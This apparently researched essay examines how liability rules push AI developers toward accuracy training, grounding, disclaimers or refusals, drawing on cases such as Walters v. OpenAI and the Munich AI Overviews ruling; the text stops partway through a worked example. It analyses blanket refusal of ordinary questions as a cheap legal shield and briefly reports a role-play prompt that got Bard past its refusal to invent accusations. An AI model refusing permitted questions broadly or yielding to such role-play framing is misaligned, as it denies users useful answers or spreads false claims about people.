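# How liability rules shape which safety investments AI developers choose to make

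## Liability, false answers and what a developer can do about them

Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. When an AI system makes a false statement that harms someone, a court or regulator may make the firm that developed it pay. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to change its product, and the possible changes differ greatly in cost and usefulness. Making the system more accurate is hard, while having it answer fewer questions or putting a warning under every answer is easy. The developer's choice depends partly on what the legal rule makes it pay for.

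A Norwegian case from 2025 began when Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether it had any information about him. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, a data protection organization, ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen had done none of this, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, and BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reported Holmen's demand that the authority fine OpenAI. How ChatGPT came to produce the story remains unclear, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* stressed.

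The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done. ChatGPT already carried a notice that it "can make mistakes". In an earlier complaint, over a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. After Holmen's exchange, the company changed ChatGPT so that it searches the web when a user asks who someone is, and the murder story stopped appearing. noyb wants more, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further, until the inaccurate results are gone. The possible responses to a false answer thus include a warning, a block, a web search and more training, and their costs differ greatly. In November 2026 noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with the Irish regulator now in the lead.

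### What a claimant must prove

Holmen relied on data protection law, but the more general route to compensation is tort law. The USC Law Library's *Tort Law Research Guide* defines a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can obtain a remedy, usually money. According to a teaching unit from the Illinois State Board of Education, the person who sues, the claimant, normally has to prove four things: the defendant had a duty to take reasonable precautions against injuring others, the defendant failed in that duty, the claimant suffered a loss (which can be a loss of reputation), and the failure caused the loss.

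The last two are easier to see in the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada. In late 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that often appears at the top of its search results, wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary and canceled his concert, according to a Canadian Press report on CKOM. The First Nation later apologized publicly. MacIsaac lost an engagement because a reader believed the text and acted on it, whereas the harm noyb describes in Holmen's case is distress and the fear that somebody might believe what he had read.

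Duty and fault are harder to prove from outside. It is unclear how much care a developer owes to a stranger named in an answer, or how much testing is enough, and the developer holds the records that would show what it did. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by two lawyers, goes further and argues that a claimant needs technical insight into the model even to prove that a statement is false and caused harm. That seems overstated, at least for falsity, since Holmen doesn't need access to ChatGPT's training data to show that he has killed nobody.

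Tort law handles fault in two main ways. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it caused only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. If a developer has taken the required care and its errors still cause harm, the injured person bears the loss under negligence and the developer bears it under strict liability.

The familiar American example of strict liability is a claim over a faulty product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the claimant generally need not prove that the seller was negligent, but must prove that the seller was in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss better than the person it injures.

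A chatbot that errs once in a million answers may not count as a defective product, and the claimant must then argue again about how good the design should have been. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's answer is a product at all. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, noted that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. MacIsaac's lawyers used both theories in their $1.5 million claim. They alleged that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that its overviews could be untrue, which is the language of negligence, and also that the overview had a defective design. MacIsaac ended the suit on 29 July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so it will not settle which theory fits.

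### Defamation and its two levels of fault

When an AI system falsely says that someone committed a crime, the main tort at issue is defamation, which is harming someone's reputation by communicating a falsehood about them. In the United States, the claimant must show that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement of fact, published it to a third party, was at fault, and caused damage.

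In American defamation law, Henderson and colleagues explain, a statement is published once it reaches a single person other than its subject, so someone who looks himself up and finds a libel has no claim on that ground alone. Holmen's own question to ChatGPT would therefore not support an American defamation suit, even though the answer was terrible. The wording of the request also matters. If a user asks which crimes a man called Brian Lee has committed and the system makes one up, it has very likely produced a false assertion of fact, but a user who asks for a story about a robbery by a man of that name knows the result is fiction.

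Fault covers both wrongful acts and wrongful omissions, according to the Digital Media Law Project, an American legal guide. How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person must prove negligence, while a public official or public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Digital Media Law Project's *Proving Fault* points out that the term is misleading because it has nothing to do with ill will. A claimant's status can also depend on the subject, so a blogger who is a well-known authority on autism research may be a public figure in a controversy about autism and a private one in any other.

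It is hard to show that a company knew a statement was false when a machine generated it and nobody at the company had read it. The lawyers in Bloomberg Government expect courts to ask instead whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model, or failed to correct a false statement after being told about it. If they are right, a public figure would struggle to win against a developer that had heard nothing about a particular falsehood, but would have a much stronger case against one that had received a letter of complaint and left the answer alone. The developer's cheapest response to such a letter is to stop the system from discussing that person. The parties in activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google still dispute whether a plaintiff can establish actual malice against an AI's maker at all. Google was ordered to defend the suit in July 2026, according to Claims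 Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) examines the suit's unusual theory of proof.

### Why language models produce false statements

Developers have not eliminated these errors because they are hard to remove. A language model learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow which, and it uses those likelihoods to generate new text. It mostly does not look anything up or copy it out. When asked what someone is accused of, an unrefined model will tend to supply an accusation, because accusations usually follow such questions. When Henderson and two colleagues tried this, GPT-3.5, a version of ChatGPT, generated a false claim that one of them, Mark Lemley, had lost a case over misappropriated trade secrets. The association may have come from his academic articles about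 trade secrets. The stronger GPT-4 did not make that mistake. These inventions, known as hallucinations, read just like true reports and can include quotations from articles that do not exist.

Private people are especially exposed to false answers because little text about them exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this mathematically for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After the first stage of training, a model should get wrong at least the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appeared only once, it should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training removes some of these errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better.

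### Five responses

A developer can reduce false answers directly by training the system for accuracy. Developers pay people, some of them highly trained professionals, to write good answers and rate the system's output, then adjust the model toward the answers that rate well. Much of this spending comes before release, and its results are uncertain because Henderson and colleagues found many techniques that help but none that is foolproof. Outsiders can estimate the finished system's error rate by asking it a few thousand questions, but a judge can tell almost nothing from one false paragraph about how hard the developer tried to make the system accurate.

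Abstention means that the system declines an individual question because it is not confident of the answer. This requires a reliable measure of confidence, which was still an unsolved research problem when Henderson and colleagues surveyed it in 2023. Training on human ratings makes a model more useful but also tends to make its confidence estimates worse. The developer has to do more research and accept lower test scores, and users lose some answers that would have been correct. A judge cannot tell from the words "I don't know" whether the refusal was justified.

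A system that uses grounding retrieves documents and writes its answer from them, usually with links. The developer pays for a search and extra computation every time, and the user waits a little longer. Outsiders can check this response more directly than the other four, by opening the link and comparing it with the answer. Grounding does not guarantee a true answer. MacIsaac has said that the accusations against him came from online articles about another man with the same surname. Henderson and colleagues warn that a link can also do harm by making something the system invented look like a citation of an authority.

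Disclaimers, notices that the output may be wrong or is not professional advice, cost almost nothing to write. They shift the burden to users, who must check the answer or take the risk, and to people such as MacIsaac, who may never see the notice shown to readers of the summary. Disclaimers are tempting to offer as proof of care because any judge can easily see them, even though they are weak evidence of how accurate the system is. Henderson and colleagues think a disclaimer would rarely defeat a claim. They argue that users ignore such notices, and that a court has already sanctioned a lawyer who filed nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. A lawyer at noyb argued that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it fails to meet it.

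Finally, a developer can use blanket refusal, where the system declines all requests about a subject or person, or all requests of a certain type, however confident it is in its answer. At the extreme, the developer withdraws the product. A filter on names is cheap to build and visible to anyone, but few people notice the true and useful answers it withholds, and the users who miss out on them have nobody to sue. Users can also get around refusals. Google's Bard chatbot declined to list accusations against Peter Henderson, but produced detailed false ones when the request began with an instruction to be a great private investigator.

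A developer worried about defamation suits could let its system write only flattering things about people, an approach similar to blanket refusal. Henderson and colleagues observe that software can sort positive from negative text with more than 97 percent accuracy on a popular test, while checking whether a statement is true remains difficult. Suppressing every accusation, true or false, would therefore cost the developer much less than suppressing only the false ones. Users would then learn nothing from the system about the harm that historical figures did.

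Kalai and colleagues mention that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. No developer would sell that model, but a developer that pays for false answers and not for missing ones has a reason to make its model say "I don't know" more often. For any liability rule, we can ask which of the five responses it makes most profitable and whether that response helps people most.

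## How courts have treated false answers so far

Few courts have ruled on a false answer from an AI system, and the two fullest rulings give developers different incentives. In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia credited OpenAI with warning its users and working harder than its competitors to avoid errors. A year later, a court in Munich gave Google no credit for the links attached to one of its AI summaries, and pointed out that Google could have compared the summary with the linked pages. Most of the other cases have ended or stalled before any judge addressed what the developer should have done.

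### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organization, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl already had the complaint. He pasted parts of it into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the same document, and it replied that it had no internet connection and could not open the link. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary of an imaginary lawsuit in which the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer was accused of embezzlement. It named that officer as Mark Walters, a host of nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights, who had never held the post. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

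Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Judge Tracie Cason at first let the case go ahead without explaining why. After the parties had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons.

One of the court's reasons was that nobody in Riehl's position could reasonably have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and had given a knowledge cutoff date that fell before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned of errors. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced what the order called "flat-out fictional responses". According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI said the answer itself contained contradictions and other "red flags".

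Cason also found no fault. Georgia judges ordinary negligence in defamation by what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in its profession would have done, and Walters offered no evidence of what that would be. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew that it made things up. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer could take every possible care and still have to pay for each mistake. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not contest this. As a public figure, at least on gun rights, Walters also needed to prove actual malice, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

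Finally, there was no loss to compensate, since Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not damaged him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before it allows punitive damages in a defamation case.

Of the five responses, disclaimers helped OpenAI most. Cason gave them weight in deciding what a reasonable reader would believe, whether OpenAI had been negligent, and whether it had acted with actual malice. Accuracy work counted on the two questions of fault. A commentary published by AEI, an American think tank, welcomed the outcome as an incentive for every developer to make similar efforts to reduce falsehoods. The ruling does provide some incentive, but a warning costs far less than better training, and the ruling does not indicate how much of either would have been enough without the other.

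ChatGPT rightly declined to open the link at first, and Walters would have had nothing to complain about if it had kept declining. It then made up an answer, but the earlier refusal still helped OpenAI because it had put Riehl on his guard.

The ruling supports OpenAI's methods less than it appears to, because only one side presented evidence about them. The law professor Eric Goldman, who called the suit terrible, drew only limited lessons from it in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He observed that if warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims, this type of lawsuit is finished. He also had doubts about relying on industry standards, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard and will probably always meet it, while a smaller developer might not.

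American courts do not usually let an industry decide how careful it has to be. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable because their boats lacked radios that could have warned of a storm, even though tugs did not customarily carry radios. Georgia's test for publishers relies more on customary professional practice. Comparing OpenAI with its competitors can show whether it lagged behind them, but not whether all of them were spending too little on accuracy.

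Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader, who had the real complaint and sat on the foundation's board. The people who canceled Ashley MacIsaac's concert believed a false summary. A court that asked what a reasonable person in their position would believe could easily reach a different conclusion, even with the same warnings.

New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic had proposed another way to judge fault. *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, by Wang and Musser, describes the clinic's brief in the case. OpenAI argued that it could not be at fault because no human can monitor answers in real time. The clinic feared that this position would leave people without a remedy even when a system repeats the same accusation and the company knows about it. It thought Walters's position was also unworkable, because nobody could release a model if knowing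 that it sometimes hallucinates were enough to prove negligence.

The clinic borrowed two tests from other areas of law. A claimant could show that an available alternative design would have reduced hallucinations without undermining what the product does. A claimant could also show that the developer had failed to monitor the system's output properly after release.

In Riehl's case, the design test would have led the court to consider whether OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to keep declining to describe a document it had not read. If so, and if OpenAI could have made the change without making ChatGPT much less useful, Walters would have had a real argument for negligence, however many warnings OpenAI displayed. The test favors accuracy training, abstention and grounding. It would rarely require blanket refusal, since a chatbot that won't discuss people or lawsuits has lost much of its function.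 It does make cases expensive, because the claimant needs an expert to describe the better design. Walters offered no expert to answer OpenAI's.

Cason's ruling doesn't bind other courts. According to yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦?* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of these disputes, no appeal had been reported by mid-November 2026.

### Munich and Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, a Google search for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam" returned an AI Overview that began by answering yes. It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed its supposed methods, such as luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly agreed to, and ended with advice for victims. The first source it listed, a law firm's article about other companies, did not mention the publisher. Google's autocomplete also suggested adding "scam"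 to the publisher's name.

The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February, by lawyer's letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, so they sent the complaint again. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview changed in the meantime, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The publisher and its subsidiary went to court for a guarantee that the old claims would not come back.

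On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the claimants' requests. Its preliminary injunction ordered Google to stop making eight kinds of statement about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages for past harm. German law does not require a claimant to prove fault to get such an order, so the court did not need to consider whether Google had been careful in general. Cason had considered OpenAI's whole effort to reduce errors, while the Munich judges examined particular sentences to decide whose statements they were and whether they were true.

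Google argued that the sentences were not its own. German courts treat a search engine as an indirect participant in any harm done by the pages it lists, and it has to act only once somebody has told it about an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, explained in 2018 that search engines cannot realistically check every page and that the internet would be unusable without search engines.

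The Munich court held that neither reason covers an AI Overview. The overview summarized its sources in new words, under its own headings, and answered the user's question directly. Above all, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the alleged connection with the other companies. Nobody else had made those claims, so the court treated them as Google's. It added that the overview is a convenience rather than a necessity, because people can find their way around the internet perfectly well using ordinary links.

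Google also argued that users know AI text is unreliable and can follow the links. In response, the court cited a rule from press law that makes a newspaper responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court thought an AI Overview worked the same way, because it gave a complete answer without suggesting that it might be wrong. The court added that the feature would lose most of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked each link.

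The ruling leaves some room for disclaimers. The overview's text carried no warning, and the court rejected an appeal to what users generally know about AI. It did not decide whether a prominent warning inside the text would have changed the outcome. Its remark about usefulness suggests that the judges would have been skeptical, since a warning strong enough to stop readers from believing the overview would also stop them from using it.

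The court reasoned that a search engine cannot investigate a stranger's web page, but Google had both its own summary and the pages its system had used to write it. Google could therefore compare them, if necessary by automated means, without contacting anyone. A comparison would have revealed the problem, because the cited article never mentioned the publisher. The judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains, because the publishers had complained. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because someone harmed by a claim that the AI invented cannot sue the source websites and would have no remedy if Google could ignore every claim that took some effort to disprove.

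The court also required Google to prove that several damaging factual claims were true. Google offered critical customer reviews, but the judges held that reviews by unknown users did not establish the claims, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the reviews in any way. The publishers lost on two points. The court considered the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency too mild to shift the burden of proof, and the accusation of unethical selling appeared in neither overview.

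The judgment favors grounding over the other four responses, provided that the developer checks the final text against the documents. Attaching links did not help Google's defense. The check would be harder to run at scale than the court's description suggests. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the startup Oumi found 91 percent of answers in AI Overviews to be correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56 percent of those correct answers. If Google published only what its links supported, it would have to drop more than half of its correct answers or find better links for them.

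The judgment also makes blanket refusal attractive, although the court did not recommend it. Google said that a machine learning revision had already removed the offending text. The judges found this insufficient because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. Each repeat could cost Google up to €250,000, so the surest way to comply is to show no AI Overview for searches about that publisher. Users would lose little if this affected one publisher, but they would lose considerably more if thousands of businesses obtained similar orders.

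The judgment isn't final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews work. There was still no sign of a decision on appeal in early December.

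Other German courts had already moved in this direction. According to the trade news site PPC Land, a regional court in Frankfurt accepted on 10 September 2025 that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview at issue was not false. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, also cites a September 2025 decision from Hamburg about something a chatbot made up and a May 2026 decision from the higher regional court in Hamm, and thinks the courts are converging. The results look similar, but the courts applied different laws, and competition law won't help a private person whom a chatbot has falsely called a murderer. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may soon consider who is responsible for generated text.

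### The American cases still open

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google has survived its first test in court. Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, says he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and about ten weeks later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received written complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements made after those complaints, between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of rape and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg.

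Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether the claimant could possibly win, so the opinion settles very little about what Google did. Google assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

Google relied on Walters to argue that its disclaimers ruled out both a reasonable belief in the statements and any inference of malice. Adams replied that Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence of which warnings Riehl saw. Starbuck's case had no evidence yet of what Google's warnings contained or who had seen them, and Adams would not assume either. Google also said the Georgia court had required proof that a reader actually believed the statement, and Adams noted that Delaware does not.

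A disclaimer may therefore win a case for a developer without sparing it the expense of litigation. This happened to OpenAI too, since Cason let the suit proceed until both sides had gathered their evidence. A warning thus reduces a developer's chance of losing more than it reduces its legal bills.

The opinion gives much more weight to what happens after a complaint. Starbuck must eventually prove that the people at Google responsible for the output knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Adams thought it possible that Starbuck's letters told those people about the same false claims, and that they could have corrected them but did not. Proof of that would be evidence of actual malice. Adams also counted his allegation that Google's AI invented sources, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of malice. Under this reasoning, a developer that reads complaints and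 acts on them is better placed than one that ignores them. The opinion does not distinguish between correcting the answer and blocking the name, although blocking is much easier.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had been deliberately engineered to be biased against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams accepted, for now, that both statements could be true. They will probably carry little weight at trial unless Google's records support them, because the chatbot could have made them up, as it allegedly did the accusations against him.

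Starbuck had already sued Meta, in April 2025, because its AI had falsely said he was at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. They settled that August without disclosing the amount, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI. Other developers therefore did not learn what the errors had cost Meta or what a court would have required of them.

Wolf River Electric's suit against Google may provide a better test than Walters did. The Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI summary wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. Walters admitted he wasn't harmed, but Wolf River, in a letter accompanying its suit, put its losses from the alleged defamation in 2024 at $24.7 million. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will need to prove only negligence. Google moved the case to federal court, but on 9 January 2026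 a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had acted too late. yam News found no later ruling on the substance as of mid-November.

Some disputes never reach court because of the cost. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as a convicted participant in a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose. He dropped the plan, mainly because of the expense. By then OpenAI had changed the answer in a newer version of ChatGPT, and an older version returned an error message when a user asked about him.

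None of the five disputes above that yam News surveyed had ended in an award of damages, and the Munich order is not one either. The verifiable cost to developers so far is mostly legal fees, plus possible fines in Germany and Meta's undisclosed settlement.

### Unsettled: Section 230 and the EU's product rules

Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, may give American developers a defense that could end many of these cases before anyone examines their precautions. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

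Whether a language model's answer counts as the developer's own content is an open question. One argument that it does is that the model composes the sentence, and in a case like Walters's no other person ever made the accusation. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, although their opinion does not bind a court. A developer can argue that its software only rearranges what others wrote, and that a summary of retrieved pages is close to the short extracts in ordinary search results. That argument is stronger when the summary repeats a false claim from a linked page than when the system invents the claim or joins true facts about two people into a false one, as MacIsaac says happened to him.

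The Munich judges answered almost the same question under German law when they held that the invented claims were Google's own. An American court that followed their reasoning would deny protection to invented claims but might still protect faithful summaries, which would affect how developers design their systems.

None of the American rulings above decides whether Section 230 applies. Cason ruled on other grounds. In its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, Google challenged damages, publication and actual malice but did not raise Section 230. It may doubt that defense or be saving it for later.

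In the European Union, the uncertainty concerns strict liability. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person will have to prove a defect but not negligence.

The directive covers only harm to individuals, and only of three kinds: death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. MacIsaac's canceled concert would fall outside it even if it had happened in the EU, as would the Munich publishers' complaint. Holmen's distress would count only if it amounted to a recognized medical condition, and he would also have to show that the false answer was a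 defect.

Cases are harder when somebody acts on a false answer and gets hurt, for instance by taking the wrong dose of a medicine. The directive covers physical injury, but according to its introductory text, information is not a product and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the older directive. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly printed "hours" instead of "minutes" in a health tip about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product.

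A developer will argue that a chatbot's bad advice is the same kind of information as bad advice in a newspaper. The injured user will answer that a newspaper is only paper carrying somebody's advice, whereas the software's purpose is to produce the answer, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The user's argument looks stronger because the EU deliberately included software in the directive, but the directive is too new for any court to have ruled on the question.

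Four of the decisions above contain reasoning that bears on the five responses:

| Decision | Accuracy | Abstention | Grounding | Disclaimers | Blanket refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia, May 2025 | Credited: "industry-leading" effort went uncontested | ChatGPT's early refusal counted as a warning to the reader | Not considered | Credited on meaning, negligence and actual malice | Not considered, but the judge rejected a rule that would have made any release negligent |
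| Frankfurt, September 2025 | Decisive: the overview was not false | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered |
| Munich, May 2026 | General accuracy played no part; a later revision of the text was not enough | Not considered | Links alone earned no credit; the court expected a check of the text against its sources | Users' general awareness of AI errors was no excuse | Not considered, but the safest way to obey the order |
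| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware, July 2026 | Left for later, though failure to correct after notice may show malice | Not considered | Invented sources may show malice | No effect before evidence of who saw them | Not considered, but one way to act on a complaint |

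## How a liability rule sets the payoff of each precaution

A developer can learn what helps in court from rulings like those in Georgia and Munich. The same response may not leave people better off, and economists of accident law have a simple model for working out whether it does.

### How much care a firm takes

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, begins with someone who can spend x dollars on care. The probability of harm, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If harm occurs, it costs H. The expected total cost to society is therefore x + p(x)H, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. Beyond x*, another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

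Under strict liability, a firm pays for its care and pays H every time harm occurs, so its average cost is x + p(x)H. Society wants to minimize the same sum, so the firm chooses x*.

Under negligence, the court sets a standard of due care. Suppose it sets the standard at x*, the level of spending that minimizes the cost of care plus expected harm, x + p(x)H. A firm that spends x* owes nothing when harm occurs, so its total cost is x*, and spending more would gain it nothing. A firm that spends less has to pay for both its care and the expected harm, which together come to at least x* + p(x*)H. That is more than x*, so the firm again chooses x*.

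*Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) gives the example of a developer deciding whether to spend an extra hour reviewing a system before release. The hour costs the developer $100 in other work. It cuts the probability of a $20,000 harm from 10 percent to 9 percent, which saves $200 in expected harm, so the review is worth doing. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is $1,900 with the review and $2,000 without it. Under negligence, it is $100 with the review and $2,000 without it. The developer does the review under either rule, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $1,800 of expected harm.

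Courts make roughly this comparison when they apply the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The formula is hard to apply because the judge has to work out x* and then find out what the firm actually did. Under strict liability, the judge needs to know only how large the harm was and who caused it.

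### How much of the activity a firm carries on

The rules differ more sharply in how they affect the amount of activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses driving as its standard example. Careful drivers still hit pedestrians now and then. Under negligence, a careful driver owes those pedestrians nothing, so he will take a trip even when the expected harm to others exceeds its value to him. Under strict liability, he pays for those accidents, so he takes only the trips whose value to him exceeds the expected harm.

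Let z be the number of times the firm carries on its activity and b(z) the total benefit. Society gains b(z) − z(x + p(x)H). The firm should increase z until the benefit of one more unit falls to x* + p(x*)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. A strictly liable firm bears both costs, so it chooses the right z. Under negligence the firm bears only x*, so it chooses a z that is too high.

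Sarel illustrates this with a developer that can launch one algorithm or two. Each needs $100 of precautions and still does $2,000 of expected harm. The first earns $2,500 and the second only $1,000, so the second costs society more than it brings in. Under strict liability the developer would make $400 from one algorithm and lose $700 on two, so it launches one. Under negligence it would make $2,400 from one and $3,300 from two, so it launches both.

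This arithmetic depends on counting the developer's revenue as the whole benefit of the algorithm. If users got $3,000 of value from the second algorithm but paid only $1,000 for it, society would be better off with it. Strict liability would then keep a useful product off the market, while a negligence rule would allow its sale.

For a chatbot that answers questions about people, z is the number of questions it answers. In this model, blanket refusal therefore counts as a cut in activity, to zero for one subject, rather than as care. Abstention also cuts activity, but only for questions where the system's confidence falls below some threshold. Since strict liability is the rule that makes firms reduce their activity, it is also the rule most likely to produce refusals.

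The model's results also depend on whether the victims are customers. In Shavell's restaurant example, if diners knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, they would pay less at the riskier ones, and every restaurant would be clean enough without liability. If they know only the average risk, no single restaurant earns more by being cleaner, and liability is needed. A user who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot resembles the diner. Ashley MacIsaac was not Google's customer in this sense, so describing him falsely could lose Google business only to the extent that its users cared whether the summary was true. Market pressure is therefore weakest for false statements about people who are not customers.

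Users can also prevent some harm by checking what the AI tells them. Sarel imagines a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT's citations. If the developer always paid for the consequences, the lawyer would have no financial reason to verify them. Courts can restore that reason by reducing or refusing his damages if he failed to take reasonable care. The objection that strict liability discourages checking is strong when the user is the victim, but weak when the victim is someone the user asked about, because that person can do nothing to prevent the harm.

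### Precautions that a court cannot see

The model so far treats care as one quantity, but a developer chooses among many kinds. This makes no difference under strict liability, because the firm compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, even if no one else could make that comparison. It matters a lot under negligence because, as Shavell notes in his survey, a court cannot include in the standard a kind of care it cannot observe, so the firm has no legal reason to take it.

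*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives examples of precautions that courts may be unable to assess. Nobody can prove afterward how often a driver checked his mirrors, and a court may never have heard of a new test that a blasting company could have used to predict danger. In the paper, the company can also build a safety barrier that costs $1,000 and reduces expected harm by $5,000. If the court treats the barrier as due care, the company builds it under either strict liability or negligence. If a test the court doesn't know about would cost another $1,000 and reduce expected harm by another $5,000, the company runs it under strict liability. Under negligence it doesn't, because building the barrier already protects it from liability.

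A negligence rule encourages AI developers to spend more on disclaimers, links and refusals, because a judge can see them, and less on better training and confidence estimates. This effect is stronger when the claimant has no expert witness, as in Walters.

Courts also misjudge the care they do examine, and these mistakes push in the opposite direction. In Sarel's example, a developer that misses the standard under negligence is $1,900 worse off than one that meets it, although the review saves only $200 of harm. A firm that fears a court may underestimate its care will therefore do more than the standard requires. Shavell shows that the result is often too much care. A developer will tend to overdo the precautions that a judge can see.

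Negligence does have the advantage that a series of cases can teach courts what good care looks like. Under strict liability, as Sarel notes, courts never learn this because they never examine care. In Walters, the only detailed evidence about OpenAI's precautions came out because the case depended on fault.

### A worked example

Suppose that a firm's chatbot answers questions about named people. In a year the answers are worth $500,000 to users, of which the firm keeps $150,000 as revenue. False answers do $400,000 of harm to the people they describe. The firm can do nothing, or it can choose one of four responses:

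- accuracy training, which costs $150,000 and leaves $200,000 of harm
- grounding, which costs $120,000 and leaves $160,000
- a disclaimer, which costs $5,000 and leaves $380,000
- refusing all questions about people, which costs nothing and ends both the harm and the value

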